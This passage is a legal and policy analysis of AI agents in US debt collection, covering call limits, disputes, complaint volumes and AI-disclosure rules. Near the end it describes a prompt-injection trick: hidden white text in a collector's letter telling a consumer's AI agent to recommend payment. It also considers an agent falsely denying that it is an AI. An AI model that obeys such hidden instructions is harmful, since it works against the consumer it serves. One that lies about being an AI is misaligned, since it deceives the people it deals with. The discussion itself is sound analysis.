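Call screening, such as Apple's iPhone feature, is a different case. TechRadar's *Call Screening in iOS 26 has finally ended my spam call nightmare* explains that once the caller answers an automated prompt, the phone's owner sees a transcript and has a few seconds to accept or reject the call. The prompt resembles the "other recorded message" that the CFPB treats as a connected call, so a screened call should count towards the seven-call limit but probably isn't a conversation. In *iOS 26 Call Screening Update*, the software vendor Layerup advertises an AI agent for work such as collections that answers the screening prompt and then carries on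 the conversation. Two machines may therefore exchange several sentences before Ana looks at her phone.

Calls to the consumer's attorney don't count towards Regulation F's seven-call limit, and neither do calls to anyone else on the regulation's list of permitted contacts, except the consumer. *Debt Collection Rule and Call Limits*, a guide from the credit union trade association NAFCU, sets out these exclusions, which don't cover AI agents or any other kind of representative. This helps Ana because the buyer could make unlimited calls to her lawyer but not to her agent.

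The law is less clear if a company runs the agent and answers calls on its own number. Under the tool reading, that number is another way to reach Ana, so calls to it and to her phone count toward the same weekly total of seven. Under the third-party reading, the company has its own count, because the CFPB applies the presumptions to everyone a collector calls. The buyer could then place 14 calls a week about one debt.

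Ana's agent could also remove the limit by accident. Calls that a person has agreed to in advance don't count toward the limit for up to seven days, or until the next conversation about the debt. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer emails a collector to say it can call her about repayment options. The collector then places eight unanswered calls in three days, and none of them count. An agent that ends every exchange with "feel free to call back" could have the same effect. Offering a single time, such as Thursday at 4 p.m., would be better because the consent ends when that time has passed.

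The person must give this consent directly, which raises the same question as consent to third-party disclosure. Here Ana would benefit if her agent's words did not count as hers.

### Who is harassed if only software hears the call?

On call frequency, a collector would have a weak argument that 28 calls annoyed nobody because only Ana's agent heard them. Both bans protect a "person", and software isn't one, but Regulation F already counts calls that go to voicemail without the phone ringing, so it doesn't require anyone to hear them. The ban on repeated calls also depends on the collector's intent, and a collector that dials Ana's number is trying to reach Ana.

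The argument is stronger under the general ban, since a message that a filter deletes may affect nobody. But the test concerns the natural consequence of the conduct, which for a dozen texts a day is probably the same whether or not this particular consumer has installed a filter.

An English court dealt with the creditor's side of this problem in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009). British Gas sent a former customer a stream of threatening letters, and argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out her harassment claim. Lord Justice Jacob pointed out that people program the computer and enter the material, and that British Gas's system had allowed the letters to go out. The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a voice agent.

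He also noted that the threats were "to be read by a real person, not by a computer", a reason that applies less well when software answers. If Ana's agent hears a threat and never tells her, she suffers none of the anxiety he had in mind. But she has told her agent to bring her any offers, so it will pass on at least some of what it hears.

Even a good agent wouldn't prevent all of the harm. If the service charges by the minute, Ana pays for the time it spends on the buyer's calls. While the agent is talking to the buyer, the hospital may not get through to offer her a shift. Notifications can also put pressure on her. TechRadar reports that the iPhone feature gives a silent alert while it handles a call and a ping if the caller leaves a message, so four calls a day could mean four reminders of the debt. Ana could ask for a weekly summary instead, but a warning about a lawsuit shouldn't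 wait for it.

The call-frequency presumption still helps when a machine answers because it depends on the number of calls, not on proof of distress. It does not determine whether a consumer who felt no distress can sue.

### Telling the collector to stop

Ana can also limit contact by naming inconvenient times, refusing a channel or ending all contact. Her agent has the clearest authority to name inconvenient times and the least clear authority to end contact.

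A collector must not contact a consumer at a time or place that it knows, or should know, is inconvenient. Unless it knows otherwise, it must not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. where she lives. If her area code and address are in different time zones, it can comply by calling only when it is between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in both. It also may not contact her at work if it has reason to know her employer forbids it. But a mobile phone isn't tied to a place, so the buyer can call Ana's mobile while she is in the laundry unless it knows she is there.

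A collector can learn from someone other than the consumer when the consumer is unavailable. In the CFPB's example, a collector must respect a note in the creditor's file that the consumer is unavailable on Tuesdays and Thursdays. If a note from the creditor is enough, a message from Ana's agent that she works from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. should be too, whatever the agent's legal status.

The agent has to keep to those hours too. When a consumer contacts a collector at a time she has called inconvenient, the collector may respond once to each message she sends, through the same medium. If Ana's agent writes at 11 p.m., the two systems could exchange emails all night without the buyer breaking this rule.

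A consumer can refuse a channel just by asking. If she tells a collector to "stop calling", it must stop calling her about any debt, unless another law requires the call. She can also bar calls to one phone number and allow them to another. Every collection email or text must include a simple, free way to opt out.

This right applies only if the person made the request. Under the tool reading, a request through Ana's agent is her request. Under the third-party reading, the buyer might ignore it, but that would be unwise, because a court could later decide that the request was Ana's and that the buyer broke the ban on using that channel. The request would also be evidence against the presumption of compliance. The rules let a collector ask follow-up questions about channels, so the buyer could stop calling and write to Ana to check. If the request turned out to be false, the pause in calls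 would have done little damage, because she would still have received letters.

A written notice ending all contact takes effect when the collector receives it. In the CFPB's example, a consumer mails a notice on August 3 and it arrives on August 6, so an email the collector sends on August 4 is lawful. An electronic notice avoids that delay. Ana's agent can draft the notice, but she is safer sending it herself, because Regulation F refers to a notice from the "consumer" and the consequences are serious.

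An agent could also send such a notice by accident. A written refusal to pay has the same effect as a request for no more contact, so a dispute email containing the sentence "Ana refuses to pay this debt" might end a negotiation she wanted to continue.

Once contact ends, the buyer can give up, sell the account or sue. In *Roberts v Bank of Scotland*, an English appeal from 2013, Lord Justice Jackson wrote that a debtor is fully entitled to refuse to talk, and that the creditor is then "thrown back upon his formal legal remedies". Deeny (2013) quotes the passage with approval in *Thomas Anthony Carlin and Maxine Karen Hughes Carlin v Santander (UK) PLC*.

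For Ana, the risk of ending contact depends on the date of her last payment. If the buyer has a few months left to sue, a notice ending contact gives it a reason to file now, when it might otherwise have waited for an offer. If the deadline has passed, she risks much less. Her agent should therefore try to find out the date before suggesting a notice.

In most cases Ana would do better to refuse phone calls and leave email and post open. Her phone stops ringing, the negotiation can continue, and both sides have a written record. Opting out of one channel doesn't normally count as a request to end all contact. An agent told to "make the calls stop" should make the narrowest request that stops them, and leave any decision to end all contact to Ana.

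### How many calls are too many?

American courts have tolerated many calls from collectors when the consumer never asked them to stop. In *Young v. Medicredit*, the court found no harassment in 79 calls over 681 days, with never more than one a day, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Holds 79 Calls in 22 Month Span Is Not Harassing* (2019). insideARM's *14 Calls in 22 Days is Reasonable, Says Court* reports that the collector in *Brayton v. Alltran* won in 2023 after calling 14 times in 22 days. The court noted that the consumer had not answered any of the calls, and so had never asked for them to stop.

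The law firm Marshall Dennehey describes a heavier campaign in *No genuine issue of material fact exists where plaintiff's unsupported recollections differ*, in which a company tried to call a woman's mobile 125 times in 135 days, with several calls on 38 of those days. The court thought the volume relatively high, but noted that she had no evidence of having disputed the debt or asked for contact to stop. The average was about 6.5 calls a week, just under the number in Regulation F.

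Requests to stop were central to *Roberts*. The bank made or attempted 547 calls to a customer in about 14 months because she had modestly exceeded the limits on her current account and credit card. She repeatedly asked it to stop, and it told her the calls would continue. The Court of Appeal upheld her award of £7,500.

However, a request to stop calling doesn't always decide a British case. In Northern Ireland, Deeny found no arguable case of harassment in 95 calls or attempts over about six months, although one of the borrowers had said he did not want to speak to the bank. The couple were £16,000 behind on a £213,000 mortgage and had five other accounts in arrears. British harassment law sets no fixed limit on the number of calls. The test is whether the conduct was grave in its context.

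The award in *Roberts* works out at less than £14 a call. One of the judges warned the bank not to treat such damages as an operating cost, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal*. Automation makes that more tempting because the calls themselves cost very little. If one consumer in a thousand sued and won £7,500, the damages would come to £7.50 for each consumer the company pursued.

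Regulators can act for many consumers at once, but their penalties may be small relative to the size of the business. In 2013, Expert Global Solutions, then the world's largest debt collection operation, agreed to pay $3.2 million over allegations that included calling people several times a day and continuing to call after they asked it to stop. The FTC described this as its largest civil penalty against a third-party debt collector. The agency said the group had more than 32,000 employees, so the penalty was about $100 per employee.

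Massachusetts has a much lower limit of two calls in seven days, and Regulation F leaves stricter state limits like this one in force. Unanswered calls count toward the Massachusetts limit. In one settlement, the state's attorney general alleged that a company had not counted calls where it didn't reach the consumer or chose not to leave a message, according to insideARM.

In August 2025, a Texas-based loan servicer agreed to a $2 million settlement and three years of monitoring, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general secures $2M settlement with loan servicer* (2025). Banker & Tradesman names the company as Cypress and reports that it allegedly exceeded Massachusetts' limit on calls thousands of times. The case also involved foreclosure prevention and missing validation notices, so the settlement amount doesn't reflect excessive calls alone.

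When clerks made the calls, their wages gave an agency a reason to stop well before the seventh call. A voice agent removes most of that cost, so more consumers are likely to receive all seven. This makes the choice of number more important and favours a low fixed limit like the one in Massachusetts, which software can follow exactly and a regulator can check from the call records. The federal tests of pattern and intent are still useful against a collector that finds a way around the number, but the consumer must be able to prove what happened.

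A consumer's agent can help with that proof. Young conceded there was no evidence that Medicredit's call records were incomplete. Ana's agent could keep its own log of every call, ask the buyer once to stop calling, and record the date and the response. If the agent answers the calls but never asks the buyer to stop, Ana may be in no stronger position in court than the consumer who left all 14 of Alltran's calls unanswered.

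## Should there be limits on how much a consumer's agent may send?

Regulation F limits how often the debt buyer may call Ana, but neither it nor the FDCPA limits how often she may write to the buyer. That mattered little when she had to write every letter herself. An AI agent can send disputes, requests for proof and complaints to regulators at almost no cost, and a company can send them for thousands of customers at once. Some limit on repetition is reasonable, and Regulation F already contains one that does little harm to people with valid claims. Fees, or rules that reject a dispute because of who helped write it, would do much more harm.

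### What a written dispute does

If Ana disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the validation notice, the debt buyer must pause collection until it sends her a copy of either verification of the debt or a court judgment. If she disputes only $300 of fees, it has to pause collection of only that $300. Under section 1006.38 of the CFPB's Regulation F, she can also pause collection by asking in writing for the original creditor's name and address, which is useful if she has never heard of the company calling her.

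A consumer can dispute a debt in writing by letter, with the reply form on the validation notice, or by email or web form if the collector accepts messages that way. A phone call doesn't count as writing. If Ana's agent tells the buyer's voice agent that she disputes the debt, she still needs to send the dispute in writing, or the buyer can keep collecting.

The pause in collection may be short. Courts have often accepted little more than confirmation of the name and amount as verification, so a collector with organized records can resume within days. A collector with no documents faces no deadline for finding them, but it can't collect until it does. A dispute that arrives after the 30 days doesn't trigger the pause, although missing the deadline isn't an admission that the consumer owes the money.

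Suppose Ana writes that she doesn't recognise the debt, and the buyer sends verification. Her agent then rewrites the letter and she sends it again, still within the 30 days. Regulation F treats the second letter as a duplicative dispute if it is substantially the same as one the collector has already answered and contains no new and material information. The wording doesn't have to match, so using a language model to rephrase the letter doesn't avoid the rule.

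The buyer must still pause when the second letter arrives, but it can end the pause with a short notice. The notice has to explain that the dispute repeats an earlier one without new information, and give the date of the earlier response. The buyer doesn't have to send the documents again.

Information is new if the consumer didn't provide it before, and material if it is reasonably likely to change the verification. In the CFPB's example, a consumer first says only that she doesn't owe the debt, then sends a cancelled check showing that she paid it. The collector can't dismiss the second dispute as a duplicate.

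Most of the work of handling repeated disputes is therefore reading them, because the tenth letter might include the cancelled check. A sender could also dispute identity, then the balance, then the interest, and each might count as a separate dispute. But a dispute can start a new pause only within the 30 days. The rule also limits only what the collector must do in response, so Ana's agent could still send a letter every hour.

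### Complaints doubled in a year

Disputes go to thousands of private companies, so the best public evidence on volume comes from complaints to the CFPB. These rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and 88 percent of the 2025 complaints were about credit or other consumer reports. Debt collection accounted for about 387,400, up from 207,800 in 2024. Much of that increase also began when people found unfamiliar collection accounts on their credit reports. Many asked collectors for the original "wet ink" contract, which suggests they were using the same templates.

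There are more complaints than people complaining, because the form lets a consumer complain about up to four companies in one session. A single error can produce a complaint against each of the three big credit bureaus and another against the company that supplied the data.

The CFPB attributes the rise in complaints to credit repair companies, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI agents that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious submissions. It doesn't estimate how many complaints AI agents sent. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

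Companies returned about 469,800 of the 2025 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9 percent of the complaints the CFPB sent them. One credit bureau made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns. The CFPB has since found that companies were applying these categories differently, though that bureau may have attracted an unusual amount of fraud.

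In 2024, companies gave non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record or stopping calls, in 27 percent of the debt collection complaints they received, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. In 2025 the share fell to 23 percent, but the number of complaints that led to such relief rose from roughly 43,000 to 70,000. The increase suggests that some of the additional complaints were valid, though collectors may have granted relief to save themselves work.

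### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB made the first changes on February 4, 2026, when it added warnings that consumers must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining about it. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports three extra pages to click through. Consumers must also attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the matter with a credit bureau, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objected that the warnings appear before complaints of every kind, including those about debt collection, but urged people to keep complaining (NCLC 2026). Somebody who wants to report a collector's calls may have had no reason to contact a credit bureau, and may give up after seeing the warnings.

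On June 24, the CFPB described a wider overhaul, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls one of the most significant since the agency began taking complaints in 2011. People who create an account now have to verify both an email address and a mobile number, and the form requires third parties to disclose their involvement. A new manual explains when companies should use each type of response. The agency planned to check addresses but had not yet started, and it was exploring a way for credit bureaus to send back complaints from people who hadn't first filed a dispute. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency said in August it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints.

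Gibb reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the agency of rewriting the portal to suit the credit bureaus. Earlier in June, Tom Feltner of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform said the revised process would have a "chilling effect" on people seeking help with many kinds of problem, not just credit reporting errors (Clark, 2026, *CFPB’s Revised Complaint Process Draws Mixed Reviews*).

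It isn't yet clear from the 2026 figures whether the changes reduced the volume of complaints. In December, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that consumer reporting complaints had grown by more than 4,200 percent. The CFPB's own figure for 2019 to 2025 was 3,654 percent, so complaints probably kept rising in 2026 if both counts start from the same year. The GAO also asked how the CFPB maintains and analyses its complaint data. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency didn't answer and that its general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

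### AI-assisted lawsuits

Lawyers who defend companies describe a similar flood of court filings. At a July 2026 webinar that Gibb summarises, Brendan Little said that 90 percent of the self-represented cases he sees are AI-assisted. Loraine Lyons cited research showing a 50 percent rise in self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release. Other speakers complained of excessive validation demands and repeated senseless motions. These accounts come from only one side, Little was describing his own caseload, and Gibb doesn't name the research that Lyons cited.

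Two more defence lawyers, Mohamed and Curran (2026), point out in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* that AI also lets a claimant file more documents within each case, though they give no counts. A company's costs can therefore rise even if the number of cases doesn't. They accept that the same tools help people with legitimate claims and advise companies not to treat AI use as a sign of a weak case.

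Independent counts of lawsuits show less dramatic changes. Consumers filed 4,534 FDCPA suits in 2025, or about 378 a month, which was more than in 2024, according to JD Supra's *December 2025 Litigation Update*. They filed 396 in January 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *January Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026). *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (Anthony and DiPasquale, 2026) reports that suits under the FDCPA and two related consumer statutes all fell between April and May. These totals don't separate people with lawyers from people without, so they can't be used to test the 50 percent claim.

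Collectors are filing more suits too. Gibb reports that debt collection lawsuits rose in 2025 in seven of the eight states that the Pew research organisation tracks, and that one debt buyer filed nearly a quarter of the suits in the sample.

### Who pays for the volume?

Creditors argue that spurious disputes make real ones harder to find and force them to automate their replies. On The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Year in Review and Look Ahead* (2026), Chris Willis said that debt settlement companies' use of AI to flood the industry with messages invites an "arms race", because he knew of no affordable way to handle so many without automation. Companies have so far kept up with complaints sent through the CFPB. In 2025 they answered 99.6 percent on time, and the share of debt collection complaints without a timely answer rose only from 2 to 3 percent. These figures don't show how carefully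 companies handled the complaints.

The economics of small debts make the creditors' worry plausible. Suppose the debt buyer spends $10 in staff time reading and answering each dispute. Twelve disputes would cost it $120, at least as much as it paid for Ana's account, so it might drop the account whether or not she owed the money. The credit bureaus' trade association similarly accuses credit repair companies of encouraging complaints to get accurate information removed, according to *Credit Washing Efforts Driving Credit Reporting Complaints* (Clark, 2025).

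Automated replies would remove that leverage, but they could also hurt Ana. Software that sends a form response to everything that looks like a template may send her one too, without processing the bank statement she attached. The two sides' agents could then exchange hundreds of messages without either checking whether the debt is correct.

Consumer advocates first point to the poor state of debt records. In 2024, 45 percent of debt collection complaints concerned debts that people said they didn't owe. Someone who receives a demand for another person's $90 medical bill may reasonably decide that disputing it isn't worth an evening of letter writing, and may pay or ignore it instead. An agent can write the letter in seconds, which makes the dispute worth sending. Some of the added messages are therefore disputes that people should have been able to make all along.

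A doubling of complaints would fit either account. Better evidence would come from checking a random sample of disputed debts against the original creditors' records, including the disputes that collectors rejected.

### How each limit would affect someone with a valid claim

A good-faith test would do Ana little harm if it depended on what she believes rather than on whether she turns out to be right. She has reason to doubt the payment date in the buyer's file, so she can honestly dispute it. An agent that disputes every account on her credit report without asking her about any of them would fail the test. Washington's version lets the collector apply the test, but the collector has money at stake. A judge is a better choice, and federal courts already require people without lawyers to check their facts and law before filing. Gibb reports that an Arizona appeals court ordered a litigant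 to pay the other side's fees for citing cases that AI had invented, even without any intent to deceive. However, no judge will see a dispute letter over $2,400 unless somebody sues.

Consumers often have to send their first dispute before they have any documents, so a strict limit of one dispute per issue would shut out later evidence, such as the cancelled check in the CFPB's example. Regulation F avoids this by letting consumers reopen the question with new evidence. Any such limit should also reset when an old error returns. Gibb describes a lawsuit by a man who says that a fraudulent student loan, linked to a 2012 data breach, keeps reappearing on his credit report after he successfully disputes it.

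Identifying the sender would be little burden for Ana. If a company sends disputes for its customers, the collector can use its name to spot duplicates and to check with the consumer that she wanted to dispute. But the collector might also use the name as a reason not to read the letter. Under Regulation V, the CFPB's credit reporting rule, a business that supplied information to a credit bureau doesn't have to investigate a dispute sent directly to it if it reasonably believes that a credit repair organisation prepared the dispute. If that exception were extended to AI agents, a wrong date could go uncorrected because the consumer had help. Verification by mobile phone could exclude people who have lost their numbers because they couldn't pay their bills.

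Even a small fee would hurt the people with the least money. A fee of $5 per dispute would discourage indiscriminate sending, because a company that sent a million letters would have to pay $5 million. But Ana might need to write to the buyer and three credit bureaus, and the $20 would be half of what she can pay toward the debt in a month. A refund for successful disputes would come too late if she didn't have the $20. Courts waive filing fees for people who can't afford them, but a similar waiver for disputes would require people to fill in another form.

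A rate cap for each consumer and each debt would barely affect Ana. She needs to send one dispute, perhaps some evidence later, and answers to whatever the buyer asks. Seven messages a week, to match the buyer's seven calls, would be plenty. A cap on each sending company would be much worse for her, because a service with 100,000 customers might reach it before sending her letter. The per-consumer cap would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but it would still let that service send one baseless dispute for every customer. It would also need an exception for a first written dispute, because a dispute held back until day 31 no longer pauses collection.

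## What must each side's agent disclose about itself and the debt?

To dispute the debt sensibly, Ana needs to know who is collecting it, how much they want and whom she originally owed. The FDCPA and Regulation F require the debt buyer to tell her this. They don't require similar disclosures from her agent, and most newer chatbot laws apply only to businesses.

### What the collector has to tell Ana

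According to insideARM, until the buyer's voice agent confirms that it has reached Ana, it can name its company only if asked. Many people hang up when a caller asks for their date of birth without explaining the call. Human collectors avoid this by offering a detail first, such as part of an address.

Two cautious AI agents could get stuck at this point, because the voice agent won't explain the call without Ana's date of birth, and Ana's agent shouldn't give that to a caller that won't say why it is calling. The simplest solution is for Ana's agent to ask for the company's name and a reference number, look the company up independently and let Ana decide whether to call back.

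Once the voice agent knows it has reached the consumer, it must say that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it gets for that purpose. In later communications it need only say that it is a debt collector. Regulation F also lets a collector leave a voicemail that doesn't reveal the debt. The message must include a business name that doesn't suggest debt collection, a request to reply, a phone number and the name of someone to ask for. The name must belong to a natural person, so a voice agent called Eve can't give its own.

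The validation notice contains most of the detail, including:

- the names and addresses of the collector and the consumer
- the current creditor and, for a card debt, the creditor on a reference date called the itemization date
- at least part of the account number, if there is one
- the balance on the itemization date, the interest, fees, payments and credits since then, and the balance now
- the last day of the consumer's 30 days to dispute the debt, and what she can ask for by then
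- a reply form

A complete notice may still omit the date Ana last paid, which is what she most needs to know. The collector can choose the itemization date from five possibilities, and the date of the last payment is only one of them. Federal law forbids a collector to sue or threaten to sue after the deadline for suing has passed, but it doesn't generally require the collector to disclose that it has passed, though some states do. Ana's agent should therefore ask in its first message for the date of her last payment and a record that proves it.

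### Who has to be misled?

The FDCPA bans any "false, deceptive, or misleading representation or means" of collecting a debt. Its examples include misstating the balance, posing as a lawyer and threatening action the collector doesn't intend to take.

Most federal courts decide whether a statement misleads by asking how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand it. Others use an "unsophisticated consumer" standard, which gives much the same result. This consumer is trusting and knows little about law or finance, but reads the whole letter with some care and doesn't invent bizarre interpretations. Ana wouldn't have to prove that the letter fooled her, but most courts require the error to be material, meaning it could affect what a consumer decides to do.

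Suppose the deadline for suing Ana has passed and the buyer writes, "Settle today for $900." Several appeals courts have held that an offer like this can mislead even if it doesn't mention a lawsuit, because the consumer may assume she'll be sued if she doesn't settle. A good language model would probably flag the deadline at once. But if the buyer's file has the wrong payment date and the model has no other record, it will calculate the wrong deadline and may report it as certain.

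Courts have already considered how the law applies to statements sent to a better-informed reader, the consumer's lawyer. In *Evory v. RJM Acquisitions* (2007), the Seventh Circuit held that such a statement is unlawful only if it would be likely to deceive a competent lawyer. It made an exception for false statements of fact, such as a wrong balance, because a lawyer may be unable to discover that they are false. The Ninth Circuit went further that year and held that the FDCPA doesn't cover statements sent only to the consumer's lawyer.

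When a collector writes to a consumer's agent, it makes more sense for courts to ask what an unsophisticated consumer would understand if her agent passed the message on accurately. They should refuse if the collector asks for a "competent model" test similar to the one for lawyers. Courts know roughly what a competent lawyer understands, but Ana's agent might run on the best model available or on a free one that is two years out of date, and the debt buyer usually won't know which. Ana may also read the message herself.

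That test would still miss some tricks that work only on software. A collector's letter could include white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to recommend immediate payment. Ana wouldn't see this instruction, but her agent might follow it, a weakness known as prompt injection. It is odd to ask how an unsophisticated consumer would understand words that no human reader would see. But the statute also bans deceptive "means", and hiding an instruction from Ana to influence her agent fits that word well, although the argument is untested.

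A collector could also influence an agent without hiding or misstating anything. *Comments of National Consumer Law Center on behalf of its low-income clients* (Saunders, Frascella and colleagues, 2024) describes collectors that use machine learning to choose the tone and timing of messages and the size of the discount for each consumer. One collector told a congressional working group that AI-written texts had increased payments in full by 25 percent. Collectors could use the same trial and error to find wording that makes a popular AI model recommend payment. The ban on misleading statements may not help Ana much if every statement in the message is true.

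### Does a voice agent have to admit that it is artificial?

The FDCPA doesn't require a voice agent to identify itself as AI. An agent that claimed to be human would be making a false statement, and arguably a material one, because someone who thinks she has told a person about her illness may expect that person to make an exception for her. An agent that didn't say whether it was AI would be harder to challenge.

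Saunders and colleagues say that many people who receive AI collection calls don't realise they are talking to a machine. They cite a 2023 TransUnion survey in which 11 percent of collection agencies used AI or machine learning and another 48 percent were developing or considering it. Of the agencies in those two groups, 53 percent were using or considering "virtual negotiators".

The main federal restriction on artificial voices, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, bans most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. The ruling, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), requires "prior express consent" except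 in emergencies or where an exemption applies.

The buyer may already have that consent. The FCC has long treated a customer who gives her number to a creditor as agreeing to calls about that debt, including calls from a collector acting for the creditor. If Ana put her mobile number on her card application, the buyer will argue that she agreed to its calls too. So the consent rule may not stop the calls, and it doesn't require the voice agent to say that it is an AI. Existing FCC rules do require an artificial-voice message to name the responsible business at the start, even if the collector would prefer not to give its name until asked.

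Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin*, courts also no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit used that freedom to reject a different FCC rule, which required written consent for telemarketing calls, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*. The AI ruling looks safer because the statute contains the word "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) says there is no viable argument that an AI voice isn't artificial. In October 2026, the consent requirement was still in place, although the FCC was considering a waiver for political calls, as Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

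In a second initiative, the FCC (2024) published a proposed rule that September that would have required callers to say when a call was AI-generated and to tell people about AI when asking for their consent. Saunders and colleagues wanted the FCC to make a person's consent cover only calls that began with the disclosure. They would have exempted simple reminders, such as a pharmacy's message that a prescription is ready, but not debt collection calls. Perkins Coie's *FCC Proposes New Rules AI Generated Content Calls and Texts* points out that the proposal covered only outbound calls, so it would not have applied if Ana had called the buyer and reached its voice agent.

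The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, by the law firm Wiley, doesn't list an AI disclosure among the FCC's October 2026 changes. Under one change it does list, callers have been able since November 25 to name a single way to withdraw consent to automated calls, such as a web page or a reply text with a standard word like "stop", if they clearly disclose it. Telling the voice agent to stop calling may therefore no longer withdraw Ana's consent under the TCPA, although Regulation F separately lets her refuse phone calls. Her agent should tell the voice agent to stop calling and also withdraw her consent by the method the caller named.

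State laws differ on when a bot must be disclosed. California's 2019 law covers bots that deceive people online to sell something or influence a vote, so it probably doesn't reach a collection call. Utah requires a business's AI to disclose that it is AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires a business to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think it was.

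California's new Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Covered companies must clearly disclose their customer service chatbots and may not present them as human. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, puts the penalty at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. But the act covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes almost all collection agencies. It also defines a chatbot by its role in customer service for the sale or delivery of goods or services (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). A large bank that collects its own card debts might fit that definition, but a debt buyer probably would not, because it has never sold the consumer anything.

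The European Union imposes the broadest disclosure duty. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to chatbots and voice agents since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. It makes no exception for a debt collector's agent that calls people in the EU.

### New York's proposal and the way to a human

Knowing that Eve was a machine did not help Ben, because Eve wouldn't transfer him to a person. On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that covers both disclosure and transfer to a person. A business would have to tell customers at the start that they were not dealing with a human. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* says that failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice.

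The rule would cover any system in which technology does "substantially all" of the communicating, including old phone menus. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19 and had not yet set an effective date.

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the right to a human would work. The city would presume a business was breaking the rule if its automated system offered no way to reach a person, but the business could try to show otherwise. One step, such as pressing 0, should put the customer in the queue and give an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback or an email address.

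California's version is similarly qualified. A covered company must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports.

New York City would also make businesses count how many automated conversations ended in a resolution without a human, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count is useful because a customer who gives up and one who gets an answer can look the same in a company's records. The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of returns and cancellations but only 17 percent of billing disputes, which are much closer to arguments over old debts.

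It isn't clear whether a debt collector's calls count as "customer service" under the proposal. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection regulates collectors separately, through a debt collection rule from February 2026 whose effective date it later proposed to change (*Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, 2026). The department could remove the doubt by adding the right to a human to that rule.

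If the right did apply to collectors, Ana's agent could press 0, wait on hold, and bring Ana into the call when a person answered. Ana would avoid the wait, and the collector's employee wouldn't have to negotiate with a machine.

### Must Ana's agent say what it is?

None of these American rules clearly requires a consumer's agent to tell a debt collector that it is AI. The laws in California, Utah and Maine, and New York's proposal, cover how businesses treat consumers. The exception is California's 2019 bot law, which applies to anyone, but only for sales and votes. The TCPA applies to whoever places the call, but the FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), describes the lines the TCPA protects as residential lines, mobile numbers and certain others. These normally don't include a collector's office line.

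The FCC's 2024 proposal might have gone further, because its definition covered any outbound call with an AI-generated voice. Saunders and colleagues asked the FCC to exclude people with disabilities who use a device to speak their own words. EPIC, a privacy group that joined those comments, repeated the request in its reply. That exclusion would not cover Ana's agent, because the agent chooses its own words.

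Article 50 of the EU AI Act could apply to a consumer's agent. It requires that people who deal directly with an AI system be told they are doing so, which would include a clerk at a collection agency. The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, not the borrower who uses it. It would not apply if another machine answers, because there would be no person to inform.

In the United States, Ana's agent probably breaks no law if it says "I'm calling about Ana's account" and only leaves out that it is an AI. Silence in a negotiation normally counts as misrepresentation only when there is a duty to speak, and Ana's $900 is worth the same to the debt buyer whether a person or an AI arranged the payment.

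Denying that the agent is AI is riskier. If the buyer's employee asks whether the caller is AI and the agent falsely says no, the buyer may rely on that answer and discuss the debt. Ana might later want to sue over that disclosure, but the FDCPA excuses a collector that made an honest mistake despite having reasonable procedures to prevent it. Asking the caller directly looks like one of those procedures, so the agent's lie could defeat Ana's claim.

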